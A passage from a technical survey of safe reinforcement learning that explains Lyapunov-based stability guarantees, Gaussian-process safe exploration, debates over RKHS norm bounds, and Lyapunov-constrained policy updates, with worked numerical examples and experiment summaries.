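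Lyapunov functions can also guide planning when the system's equations are known. *Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis* (Perkins and Barto, 2001) uses them to prove that a path to the goal exists and that search algorithms such as A* will find it, again with a simulated arm as an example. The 2002 paper proposes a similar use for dynamic programming, which computes near-optimal policies on a grid of states. A coarse grid may give a policy that never reaches the goal, but a fine one becomes unmanageable in many dimensions. If every policy in the search reaches the goal, even a coarse grid yields a working policy, and a finer one improves it.

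Kretchmar's *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (2000) had already handled partly unknown dynamics differently. A conventional linear controller runs the system, and a neural network adds a small correction that it learns by trial and error. Robust control theory represents the unknown parts of a system as an uncertainty of limited size and tests whether the closed loop is stable for every possibility within the limits. Kretchmar treats the network's nonlinearity as one such uncertainty and changes in its weights as another. The test then gives a region around the current weights within which the system is stable even while the weights are changing. The algorithm lets the network learn freely inside this region and stops it at the edge.

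This avoids the hand-made Lyapunov function and exact model that Perkins and Barto's method requires. But Perkins and Barto noted that Kretchmar's theory covers only certain forms of dynamics and learning agents, while theirs covers almost any. Kretchmar's stability test needs a linear model with bounded uncertainties, and the agent must be a network whose structure the test can analyse.

For unknown dynamics, Perkins and Barto proposed the robust control Lyapunov function, which works for a whole class of systems. In the running example, suppose the engineer knows only that the growth factor a in x′ = ax + x³ + u lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Under u = −x the closed loop is x′ = x(a − 1 + x²), and x² falls for every a in this range as long as x² < 0.3. One function and one controller cover the whole class, but the certified region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 0.707 to |x| < 0.548. An agent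 that started with several such controllers could learn on the real machine which of them suit the actual value of a.

They offered this as a conjecture and did not test it. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe a decisive shift since 2017 from methods that use a model to methods that do not. A robust control Lyapunov function does not go that far, because the engineer must still fix the class of systems in advance. A wider class leaves a smaller region that the agent can safely use, even if data from the machine would soon have narrowed the range of *a*.

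## Expanding a safe region with a Gaussian-process model

While it runs, a learning algorithm can start with a rough model and a small region where its controller works, take measurements inside that region, and use them to refine the model and certify a larger region. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) did this for a fixed policy in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*. A year later, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method to a policy that improves as data arrive. Both methods work without the exact equations of motion on which Perkins and Barto built their controllers, but they need a numerical bound on how complicated the unknown part of the dynamics is. Critics argue that engineers have no way to supply this bound.

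### Gaussian-process models of the dynamics

The 2017 version splits the dynamics into a prior model h, which comes from physics, and its unknown error g, so that x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u). In the running example, an engineer might believe that x′ = 1.3x + u when the truth is x′ = 1.5x + x³ + u, which makes g(x) = 0.2x + x³. Every observed step gives a noisy measurement of g. From x = 0.3 with u = −0.3, the state goes to 0.177 and the prior model predicts 0.09, so g(0.3) is about 0.087.

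A Gaussian process turns such measurements into predictions at every other point. It treats the unknown values of g as jointly Gaussian random variables. A function called the kernel, k(z, z′), sets the covariance between the values at two points, where z stands for a state and an input together. After n measurements y with noise of standard deviation s, the predicted value of g and its variance are

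μ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹kₙ(z),

where K holds the kernel values between pairs of measured points and kₙ(z) those between z and each measured point.

A popular kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two points and ℓ is a length that the designer chooses. Before any data, the standard deviation σ is 1 everywhere. After one measurement with s = 0.1, σ is about 0.1 at the measured point, 0.8 at distance ℓ, and almost 1 again at a few times ℓ. With a larger ℓ, one measurement therefore reduces σ over a greater distance.

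The stability argument requires a band around the prediction that contains the true function at all points simultaneously. A model is "well calibrated" if, for some factor β, the band μ ± βσ does this with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user picks.

### The 2016 method: one policy, a growing region

The 2016 method works in continuous time, where the rate of change of the Lyapunov function is V̇ = ∇V·(h + g). Because this expression is linear in g, V̇ has a Gaussian prediction whenever g does. For a single state variable, the standard deviation of V̇ is |∇V| times that of g. The algorithm can therefore compute an upper confidence limit on V̇ at any state and look for states where that limit is negative.

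The algorithm evaluates the limit on a grid with spacing τ and requires a value below −Lτ, where L is a Lipschitz constant of V̇, so that V̇ is also negative between grid points. A binary search then finds the largest level set in which every grid point meets this requirement. The algorithm measures g at the state in that set where σ is largest, updates the model and searches again.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum balancing upright, with a motor too weak to recover from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. Their prior model was linear, ignored friction and used a mass of 0.10 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. An LQR controller designed on this model supplied both the policy and a quadratic Lyapunov function. The region of attraction computed from the prior model alone was too large and included states from which the pendulum would fall. Learning started from a safe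 set of 5 degrees and 10 degrees per second, and after 100 measurements the learned region lay inside the true one. It was smaller partly because of the margin Lτ.

### The 2017 algorithm

The 2017 algorithm works in discrete time and also changes the policy. From here on, v is the Lyapunov function, V(c) is its level set for the constant c, and μ(x, u) is the predicted next state, including the prior model's contribution.

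In discrete time, v has to be evaluated at the next state, and a nonlinear function of a Gaussian prediction is no longer Gaussian. Berkenkamp and colleagues get around this with a Lipschitz constant L_v of v. If the next state lies within βσ of μ, then v at the next state lies in the interval

v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v βσ(x, u).

Call its upper end v⁺(x, u) and its lower end v⁻(x, u). The theoretical version also intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so that later data can never widen it. One round of the practical algorithm goes as follows:

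1. Fit the Gaussian process to all measurements so far.
2. Adjust the policy π by gradient descent to lower its estimated cost, with a penalty on states where v might not decrease enough.
3. At each grid state x, test whether v⁺(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv·τ. The last term is a margin for the states between grid points.
4. Find the largest c for which every grid state in V(c) passes. This V(c) is the certified region.
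5. List the pairs of state and input that are safe to try, namely those with x in V(c) and v⁺(x, u) ≤ c.
6. Choose the listed pair with the widest interval v⁺ − v⁻, drive the system to that state, apply that input and record where the system goes.

The penalty in step 2 encourages the Lyapunov function to decrease but does not guarantee it. Steps 3 and 4 provide the safety by testing whatever policy the gradient descent produces. If the new policy has a smaller certified region than the old one, the algorithm can go back to the old one.

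Step 5 gives the learner more freedom than Perkins and Barto's forced-descent agents had. An exploratory input may raise v as long as the next state stays in the certified region, since the policy can bring the system back from there. In the running example, where v = x², suppose the certified region is |x| ≤ 0.6 and the model predicts the next state correctly with βσ = 0.05. At x = 0.3 the learner may try any input between about −1.02 and 0.07. An input of 0.05 moves the state to 0.527, which triples v but keeps the state inside the region.

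### From grid points to every state

A computer can test only finitely many states, and descent has to hold at all of them. The margin L_Δv·τ closes this gap. Suppose every state lies within distance τ of a grid state, measured as the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Moving from a state to its nearest grid state changes v(x) by at most L_vτ. It changes the policy's input by at most L_πτ, so state and input together change by at most (1 + L_π)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v times that. The total is L_Δv·τ, with

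L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Here L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper follows directly.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose the dynamics and the policy have these Lipschitz constants and the model is well calibrated. If v⁺(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv·τ at every grid state in V(c), then with probability at least 1 − δ, v decreases at every state in V(c), and V(c) is a region of attraction.

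For the closed loop x′ = x(0.5 + x²) on |x| ≤ 0.6, with v = x², the slope of v is at most 1.2 and the slope of the closed loop is at most 0.5 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.58. The margin is therefore (1.2 × 1.58 + 1.2)τ, or about 0.0031 for τ = 0.001. The general formula gives 0.0074 because it bounds the dynamics and the policy separately, so it doesn't account for u = −x cancelling part of the growth.

With a perfect model, the state x = 0.6 passes the test because v falls from 0.36 to 0.266, a drop thirty times the margin. Model uncertainty reduces the decrease that the learner can guarantee. At x = 0.5, the state passes only if the uncertainty βσ in the next state is at most 0.089. The engineer's prior model is off by 0.225 there, so the learner cannot certify that state until it has data from nearby. At x = 0.1, the limit on βσ is only 0.0036.

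### The gap around the origin

Closer to the origin, the test fails even with a perfect model. The drop in v is about 0.75x² near zero, which is less than the margin of 0.0031 once |x| is below about 0.064. This happens in every such problem, since the drop shrinks to zero at the origin and the margin stays the same. A finer grid shrinks the region where the test fails, but slowly, since making τ a hundred times smaller makes the region only ten times smaller.

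Local Lipschitz constants help more, because x² is almost flat near zero and the margin can shrink along with |x|. In the example, this cuts the gap from 0.064 to about 0.004, but some gap always remains.

If Theorem 2 is read literally, then, no level set can satisfy it, because every level set contains states near the origin. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this by assuming that the initial policy π₀ makes the system converge from every state in a small initial set. For those states and the inputs that π₀ chooses there, they start the confidence interval below v(x) − L_Δv·τ, so the test passes automatically. They acknowledge in their appendix that this admits initial policies that are safe but fail the strict test. The interval is then no longer a true bound. At x = 0.01, for example, it puts v at the next state below −0.003, although v is never negative. The exemption also covers only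 π₀, so if a policy update changes how the system behaves near the origin, convergence there needs a new argument.

Another way is to exclude a small ball around the origin and require descent only outside it. Descent then brings the state into the ball after finitely many steps, and a separate check shows that the state does not leave. In the example, any state with |x| ≤ 0.064 moves to one with |x| ≤ 0.033, so it stays in the ball. This proves only that the state ends up close to the origin. To prove convergence to the origin, one can also use the linear approximation x′ = 0.5x, which is stable and accurate at that scale.

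### The cost of the grid

With τ = 0.001, the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 needs 600 grid states, spaced 0.002 apart. In four dimensions, the spacing has to shrink to 0.0005 to keep τ at 0.001, because τ is the sum of the differences across all four coordinates. The grid then needs 2,400⁴, or about 3.3 × 10¹³, states. Testing them at a million per second would take over a year, and the algorithm has to repeat the tests after every policy update. Perkins and Barto's robot arm had six state variables, so it would need an even larger grid at the same τ and range.

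Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using a fine grid only where necessary. They also point out that the computation need not run in real time, because a certified policy remains safe to run during the next update.

### What the theorems promise and assume

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to the whole learning process.

**Theorem 3.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region V(cₙ) lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy πₙ in every round n.

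The confidence band holds for all rounds at once, so δ covers the entire run and the risk does not add up from round to round.

Theorem 4 compares the algorithm's exploration with that of a hypothetical algorithm that starts from the same safe set S₀, is given the Lipschitz constants, always finds the best policy, and can learn v at the next state to within ε for any state–input pair it can safely try. Let R_ε be the set of pairs that the hypothetical algorithm eventually classifies as safe, and let R₀ be the corresponding set when ε = 0.

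**Theorem 4.** If the learner always measures the most uncertain safe pair, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

- every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction;
- no measurement takes the system out of the true region of attraction;
- after a finite number n* of measurements, the learner's safe set contains R_ε, and it never extends beyond R₀.

The number n* is the smallest n for which

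n / (βₙ²γₙ) ≥ C·q·L_v²·(|R₀| + 1) / ε²,

where q is the number of state variables, |R₀| counts the pairs in R₀, and C = 8/log(1 + s⁻²). The quantity γₙ has nothing to do with discounting. It is the largest amount of information that n rounds of measurements could provide about g. (The theorem as printed has L_v² in the denominator, but the proof puts it in the numerator, which makes sense because a steeper v needs more accurate data.) The bound is very loose. For the one-dimensional example with 600 states, 100 possible inputs, s = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 750 million measurements multiplied by βₙ²γₙ. It proves that exploration finishes, and says little about how long a real learner would need.

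The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- *Lipschitz dynamics and policies.* The system is deterministic, and the designer knows Lipschitz constants for h, g and every policy the algorithm may try.
- *A calibrated model.* A known factor βₙ makes the confidence band valid everywhere and in every round.
- *A bounded norm.* The error g has a norm of at most B_g, a known number, in the function space that belongs to the kernel. For a Gaussian process, this is what provides βₙ.
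- *A given Lyapunov function.* It is continuously differentiable, and its slope is zero only at the origin. A poor choice limits the certified region no matter how much data the learner collects.
- *An initial safe policy.* It makes the system converge from some small set around the origin.
- *Full observation.* Sensors measure the complete state, with noise whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones.
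- *Reachability.* The learner can bring the system to any state it selects inside the certified region.

Theorems 2 and 3 hold for any calibrated model, not just a Gaussian process. Theorem 4 adds the norm bound and the reachability assumption. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes the reachability assumption more bluntly, as relying on someone to reset the system by hand at every time step.

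### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, again with limited torque and a prior model with too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. They used the policy's value function as v and stored it as a piecewise-linear surface over the grid. The Gaussian process combined a linear kernel with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the exponential kernel above.

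The optimal policy for the prior model pushed too weakly and stabilized the pendulum only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also brought the pendulum upright with far less deviation, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

The run differed from the theory in several respects. The largest difference is that the experiment set β to 2 instead of calculating it, because the theoretical band was too wide for efficient learning. In the 2016 paper the gap was enormous. Its formula makes the multiplier of σ at least 484√γₙ for 100 measurements and δ = 0.01, and its experiment also used 2. The 2017 paper adopted a much tighter formula,

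βₙ = B_g + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

but even this can never be smaller than B_g.

A band of two standard deviations gives about 95 percent confidence at one state chosen in advance. A region of attraction requires the Lyapunov function to decrease at all its states, and an error somewhere in the region is more likely than an error at one given state. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that β = 2 gives confidence per state and not jointly. Theorem 3 therefore does not cover their pendulum experiment, where the evidence of safety is that the pendulum did not fall.

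They also used local Lipschitz constants for v. This remains rigorous if each constant holds over the whole cell and the whole confidence interval to which it applies. Finally, the practical algorithm lacks the exploration guarantee of Theorem 4. Its gradient descent may not find the policy with the largest certified region, and the algorithm tries only inputs close to those of the current policy.

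### Can anyone know the norm bound?

The norm is that of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains finite sums of weighted copies of the kernel, g(z) = Σᵢ αᵢk(zᵢ, z), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ). A single copy of the exponential kernel with height 3 has norm 3. Doubling a function doubles its norm, and rapid wiggles also raise it. The bound B_g limits the size and roughness of the model error g and determines a Lipschitz constant for it. If B_g is too small, the confidence band and the grid margin may both be too narrow.

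Engineers can often bound a function's slope. In the running example, the slope of g = 0.2x + x³ is at most 1.28 for |x| ≤ 0.6. The function's norm, however, depends on the kernel. For the exponential kernel it is not finite, because the space of that kernel contains no polynomial except zero. A Matérn kernel does give a finite norm on this interval, but an engineer could not infer it directly from the physics.

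*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection in detail. Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a controller's settings by trial and error while avoiding any setting whose performance falls below a threshold, and it relies on the same kind of confidence band. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known formulas for the norm and found none that gives an upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large bound for safety does not solve the problem, because it is unclear how large would be enough, and the band may become so wide that the algorithm cannot certify any new setting as safe.

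They then tested what happens when the band is wrong. They generated a function with a known norm and ran the optimizer on it 10,000 times under each of three rules:

| How the optimizer set β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |
| Calculated from a norm of 2.5, too low | 1,338 |

The calculated bands were meant to fail in at most 1 percent of runs, or 100 runs. All three results come from a single function, so they do not give a typical failure rate. They also do not carry over directly to the pendulum, where v may decrease even at a state where the confidence band is wrong. But they show that the theory works when its assumption holds, and that the bands can fail with either the usual shortcut or a bad guess. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a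 shorter account for control engineers, concludes that algorithms that need the norm bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy removes the norm from the safety argument. It assumes that the noise is at most E and that the function has Lipschitz constant L. If a measurement at x gives y, then the function's value at x′ is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance. The optimizer tries x′ only if this lower bound is above the threshold. It still uses the Gaussian process to find promising settings, but a poor prediction can no longer cause a failure. Under the two assumptions, safety is certain and not just probable. However, Fiedler and colleagues lose the proof that the optimizer explores everything it safely could.

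The same remedy would suit the stability problem, because the 2017 method already assumes Lipschitz constants for the dynamics. It would need more data, though, because a Lipschitz bound widens steadily with distance from the nearest measurement, whereas a Gaussian process can combine several measurements into a narrow band between them. The remedy also still requires knowing the Lipschitz constant L, and estimating L on the machine requires trials that must themselves be safe.

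Other researchers try to estimate the norm from data, but finite data give only a lower bound because the true function may spike between measurements. *PACSBO* (2024) removes the need to know the norm in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) overestimates it from samples and proves that the resulting optimizer is safe. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), however, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler wrote that no reliable method with a solid theoretical foundation existed yet, and proposed one.

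Their method fits the smoothest possible function through increasingly dense samples and tracks its norm, which rises towards the true value. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, they prove the kind of rate at which the remaining gap closes, which lets them extrapolate to the limit. If the squared norm went from 60 to 80 to 90 as the spacing was repeatedly halved, each increment would be half the previous one, and the limit would be 100, for a norm of 10. The method needs noise-free samples from the whole domain, and all of them must be safe to take. That suits a function that engineers can evaluate on a computer, such as a slow controller they want to replace with a fast approximation. A learner on a real machine has noisy sensors and may enter only the region it has already certified, so the objection still stands for safe exploration.

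One can avoid the need for a norm bound by assuming that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process, as in the 2016 pendulum experiment. Wenzel and colleagues consider this assumption unsuitable for many control problems, where the machine has one fixed, unknown behaviour and the guarantee should hold for that machine.

### Gaussian-process methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the confidence band but mostly avoids the grid. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a survey by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), pairs Gaussian processes mainly with model predictive control, though it also lists controllers based on control Lyapunov functions. A model predictive controller plans a sequence of inputs at every step, applies the first one and then plans again. If each plan must end in a set where a known controller keeps the system safe for every model within the confidence band,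 the system is stable without the need to check a level set point by point. The designer still has to choose a prior mean, a kernel and a noise model. For model-free reinforcement learning, the survey lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

Other designs use a Lyapunov function for the known part of the system. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) assumes a known linear model with a stabilizing controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function, and the Gaussian process learns only the remaining nonlinear part. *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) uses the learned model to cancel the nonlinear forces, much as feedback linearization did for Perkins and Barto's arm. It aims for practical stability, in which the error shrinks to a small remainder but need not vanish. *Streaming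 Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (2025), which updates its model during operation, adds a term to the descent condition to offset part of the remaining disturbance.

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran their 2016 and 2017 region-of-attraction experiments in simulation. Before the 2017 paper, members of the same group had used a related method, safe Bayesian optimization, to tune a controller on a real quadrotor. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that this method produces a policy for one task and requires resetting the system between trials.

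The most recent hardware results come from Wendl and colleagues, whose method starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, the method adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy took over. If the sum would reach a fixed budget, the cautious policy acts instead. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget throughout learning, and they report that the method worked on standard benchmarks and physical hardware. The proof still assumes a known norm bound. In the experiments, neural networks replace the Gaussian process, which lets the method handle larger problems than a grid could. The guarantee covers only total cost, so a system can satisfy it without ever settling at a target.

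## Lyapunov constraints on policy updates

Wendl and colleagues used a cautious backup policy to keep an agent's total harm within a limit. A Lyapunov-style function can do the same. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) built a function L whose value at each state is an upper bound on the agent's expected harm from that state onward. A condition linking L at one state to L at the next then limits the total over a whole episode. As in Lyapunov's method, a one-step check has a long-run consequence, but L need not fall at every step, and the theory does not claim that the system settles at an equilibrium.

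Chow and colleagues also criticized earlier Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning for relying on functions designed by hand. They construct L from a policy that already respects the limit.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a stage cost r(x, a), a starting state x₀ and the probabilities P(x′|x, a) of each next state. The policy may be random, and π(a|x) is the probability that it chooses action a in state x. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a constraint cost d(x), which measures harm, and a limit d₀. Let D_π(x) be the expected total constraint cost from state x to the end of the episode under policy π. The task is to find the policy with the lowest expected total stage cost among those with

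D_π(x₀) ≤ d₀.

Suppose a robot can take a long road of 10 steps with no obstacles, or a short road of 4 steps that crosses two obstacles, each with a constraint cost of 1. If the average cost per episode is limited to 1, the best policy takes the short road half the time, which gives an average of 7 steps and one obstacle. This policy satisfies the limit even though half of its episodes have a cost of 2.

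A CMDP can also limit the probability of ever entering a hazardous region. The designer adds a bit to the state that records whether the agent has already been there, and assigns a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected total cost is then the probability of entering.

If the probabilities are known and there are finitely many states, a linear program solves the problem exactly. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. A learner doesn't know the probabilities and may face too many states for a linear program. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which minimizes the stage cost plus λ times the constraint cost and adjusts λ during training. Chow and colleagues object that this method ensures safety only once it has converged, and the agent has to run many policies before then.

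### From one state to a whole episode

Chow and colleagues assume that every episode ends within T̄ steps under any policy, though a discount factor can replace this assumption. They require L to be non-negative, zero once the episode has ended, and at most d₀ at the starting state. At every other state, L and the policy must satisfy the Bellman inequality

d(x) + Σₐ π(a|x) Σₓ′ P(x′|x, a) L(x′) ≤ L(x).

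The double sum is the expected value of L at the next state, so the inequality requires L to fall on average by at least the constraint cost incurred at each step. Over an episode, L falls from L(x₀) to zero, so the expected total constraint cost is at most L(x₀), which is at most d₀. Any policy that satisfies the inequality at every state therefore respects the limit d₀, however the agent found it.

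Where d(x) is zero, L may stay constant, so the agent can keep moving among these harmless states until the episode ends. The inequality holds only on average, so a single step can raise L. This makes L a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is no higher than its current value.

### Dividing the unused allowance

The construction starts from a baseline policy π_B that already meets the limit. The baseline's expected constraint cost, D_B, satisfies the Bellman inequality with equality and can serve as L. But this choice is strict, because the new policy could not have a higher expected constraint cost than the baseline from any state, even if the baseline used only a small part of the limit.

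Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 and let L(x) be the expected total of d + ε from x onward under the baseline. Let Q_L(x, a) be the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the baseline:

Q_L(x, a) = d(x) + ε(x) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x, a) L(x′).

Averaging Q_L over the baseline's actions gives L(x). Substituting this into the Bellman inequality turns it into a constraint on the new policy at each state:

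Σₐ (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε(x).

A larger ε(x) gives the new policy more freedom at x, but L(x₀) must not exceed d₀. Let N(x) be the expected number of visits to x per episode under the baseline. The auxiliary cost then comes from a linear program:

maximize Σₓ ε(x), subject to Σₓ N(x) ε(x) ≤ d₀ − D_B(x₀) and ε(x) ≥ 0.

The solution puts the whole allowance on the state that the baseline visits least, because a unit of ε uses up the least allowance there. The new policy gets a lot of freedom in a state it may hardly ever see and none elsewhere. If ε has to be the same in every state, the solution is

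ε = (d₀ − D_B(x₀)) / (expected episode length).

With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 2 and an expected length of 100 steps, ε is (5 − 2)/100 = 0.03. Suppose the baseline always takes the same action in some state, and another action has a Q_L that is 0.5 higher. The new policy may take the other action with probability p only if 0.5p ≤ 0.03, so p is at most 0.06. If all 100 steps offer such a choice and the episode's length does not change, the extra constraint cost is 100 × 0.06 × 0.5 = 3, which is the full difference between the baseline cost and the limit.

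Delay also uses up the allowance, because Q_L includes ε for every remaining step. A harmless action that lengthens the episode by 10 steps raises Q_L by 0.3, so the policy may take it at most 10 percent of the time.

### Safe policy iteration

The basic algorithm, safe policy iteration, repeats three steps:

1. Compute ε and L, using the current policy as the baseline.
2. Compute the current policy's expected total stage cost from every state.
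3. At each state, choose the action probabilities that minimize the expected stage cost, subject to the constraint from L. The result is the new current policy.

Chow and colleagues prove three properties:

- *Feasibility.* If the initial policy meets the limit, so does every later one. This follows from adding up the Bellman inequality over an episode.
- *Improvement.* The expected stage cost never rises from any state. The current policy satisfies its own constraint, so step 3 can always keep it if nothing better is available.
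- *Convergence.* The sequence of policies converges, provided that small extra terms in the two optimization problems break ties.

Convergence here refers to the policies, not to the state of the system, and the policies may converge to one far from optimal. Suppose an agent passes two junctions in an episode of about 100 steps, and each junction offers a shortcut across one obstacle. One shortcut saves 1 step, the other saves 10, and the limit is one obstacle per episode. The best policy always takes the shortcut that saves 10 steps.

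If the algorithm starts from a baseline that avoids both obstacles and uses a constant ε, each update lets the agent take both shortcuts slightly more often. When the allowance runs out, the agent takes each shortcut about half the time and saves fewer than 6 steps on average. The algorithm can't then shift the risk from one junction to the other, because with ε at zero the expected constraint cost may not rise at any state.

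Chow and colleagues prove optimality only if the baseline is already close to an optimal policy. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the amount of probability that one would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other at a given state. Let TV(x) be this distance and D_max the highest constraint cost of a single step. One of their two conditions is that at every state

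2T̄ · D_max · TV(x) ≤ (d₀ − D_B(x₀)) / T̄.

In the numerical example, with T̄ = 100 and D_max = 1, TV(x) may be at most 0.00015. A deterministic baseline that differs from a deterministic optimal policy in even one state has a TV of 1 there. The theorem therefore covers only baselines that are almost optimal everywhere. The condition is also hard to check because it requires the distance to an unknown optimal policy. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their practical algorithms have no optimality guarantee, but report that they are often close to optimal.

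### Grid-world experiments

The test problem was a 25 × 25 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. Each move had a cost of 1, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1,000. The agent had a 5 percent chance of moving to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Each obstacle it passed through added 1 to a constraint cost, for which the standard limit was 5. An episode lasted at most 200 steps.

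In the planning experiments, Chow and colleagues gave the algorithms all the probabilities and varied the share of obstacle cells from 0 to 50 percent, averaging the results over 20 trials. Safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well at every density. Safe value iteration, a variant that updates its cost estimates and policy together, also always met the limit, but numerical instability hurt its performance on crowded grids. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but broke the limit as obstacles became denser.

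Two more cautious methods met the limit but hardly improved on the initial policy. One of them spreads the limit evenly over time, so the expected constraint cost of the next step may be at most 5/200 = 0.025. If random moves are equally likely to lead to each of the four neighbouring cells, an agent in a cell with obstacles on three sides exceeds this per-step limit, because it has a 3.75 percent chance of landing on an obstacle even when it heads for the free side. Chow and colleagues' method is less restrictive because it compares each new policy with a baseline that faces the same noise.

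They also compared computation times on a 60 × 60 grid. Each policy update took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 updates, or roughly 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration needed about 200, or roughly 5,000 seconds. The exact linear program took more than 9,500 seconds but found an optimal policy.

For problems with unknown probabilities, Chow and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks. Three networks estimate the future stage cost, the future constraint cost Q_D, and the number of steps remaining Q_T. The last two estimates are combined as Q_L = Q_D + εQ_T. The program solves the constrained action-selection problem for a sample of states, and a policy network learns to imitate the solutions. Safe DQN does this with a form of Q-learning, while safe DPI estimates the costs of the current policy before improving it.

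They tested both on the grid with limits of 1 and 5, giving the agent either its position or an image of the map. Both algorithms learned policies with good returns, in some cases close to those of unconstrained learners. Once either had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. The Lagrangian versions often had lower returns, exceeded the limit more during training and depended heavily on their starting conditions, even after an extensive search for the best multiplier.

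The learners started from a random policy, which might not meet the limit, so the feasibility theorem did not cover early training. Their later safety is encouraging, but the evidence comes from experiments on one family of small grids.

### Continuous actions

A robot's speed and steering can take infinitely many values, so a program can't list the probability of each action. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to such problems, and Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, published a revised version. Both use a discount factor γ, which changes the constant auxiliary cost to

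ε = (1 − γ)(d₀ − D_B(x₀)).

For γ = 0.99 and an unused allowance of 3, this again gives 0.03. The two papers describe two ways to impose the Lyapunov constraint on a policy network.

*Parameter projection* changes the network's weights θ. It replaces the expected stage cost and the constraint with linear approximations around the current weights, and penalizes large changes in the policy. Because there are infinitely many states, it also averages the constraint over a sample of them. With the constant ε, the averaged constraint is the same as in constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017.

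Averaging the constraint over sampled states weakens the guarantee. Suppose ε is 0.03, and an update raises the expected Q_L by 0.05 at one sampled state and by 0.01 at another. The average is 0.03, so the update passes, although it breaks the Bellman inequality at the first state. The total stays within the limit if the new policy visits the two states equally often, but not if it visits the first more often. Updates must therefore be small enough that the policy's visit frequencies barely change. The original constraint doesn't need this restriction because it holds at every state, however often the policy visits each one.

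*Action projection* leaves the weights unconstrained and corrects each action before the agent carries it out. Let a_θ be the action that the network proposes, a_B the baseline's action and g the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, evaluated at a_B. In its simplest form, the correction finds the action closest to a_θ that satisfies gᵀ(a − a_B) ≤ ε, which is

a = a_θ − λg, where λ = max(0, (gᵀ(a_θ − a_B) − ε) / gᵀg).

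With a single action variable, suppose a_B = 0, a_θ = 0.2, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.03. The proposed action would raise Q_L by about 0.1, which exceeds ε. The formula gives λ = 0.28 and a corrected action of 0.06, which raises Q_L by 0.03, the limit. The 2020 version can also pull the action towards the baseline before projecting it. Since the correction has a formula, the learning algorithm can treat it as the last layer of the network and train through it.

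Both kinds of projection work with DDPG and PPO, two standard algorithms for continuous actions. DDPG reuses data from earlier policies, whereas PPO collects fresh data for each update. Chow and colleagues tested all four combinations on these simulated tasks:

| Task | Goal | Counts towards the limit | Steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Run fast on two legs | Steps at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
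| Point-Circle | Run around a circle of radius 15 | Steps more than 2.5 from the centre line | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Collect 2 apples among 8 bombs | Bombs collected | 15 | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) |
| Ant-Gather | Collect 8 apples among 8 bombs on four legs | Bombs collected | Up to 500 | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) |

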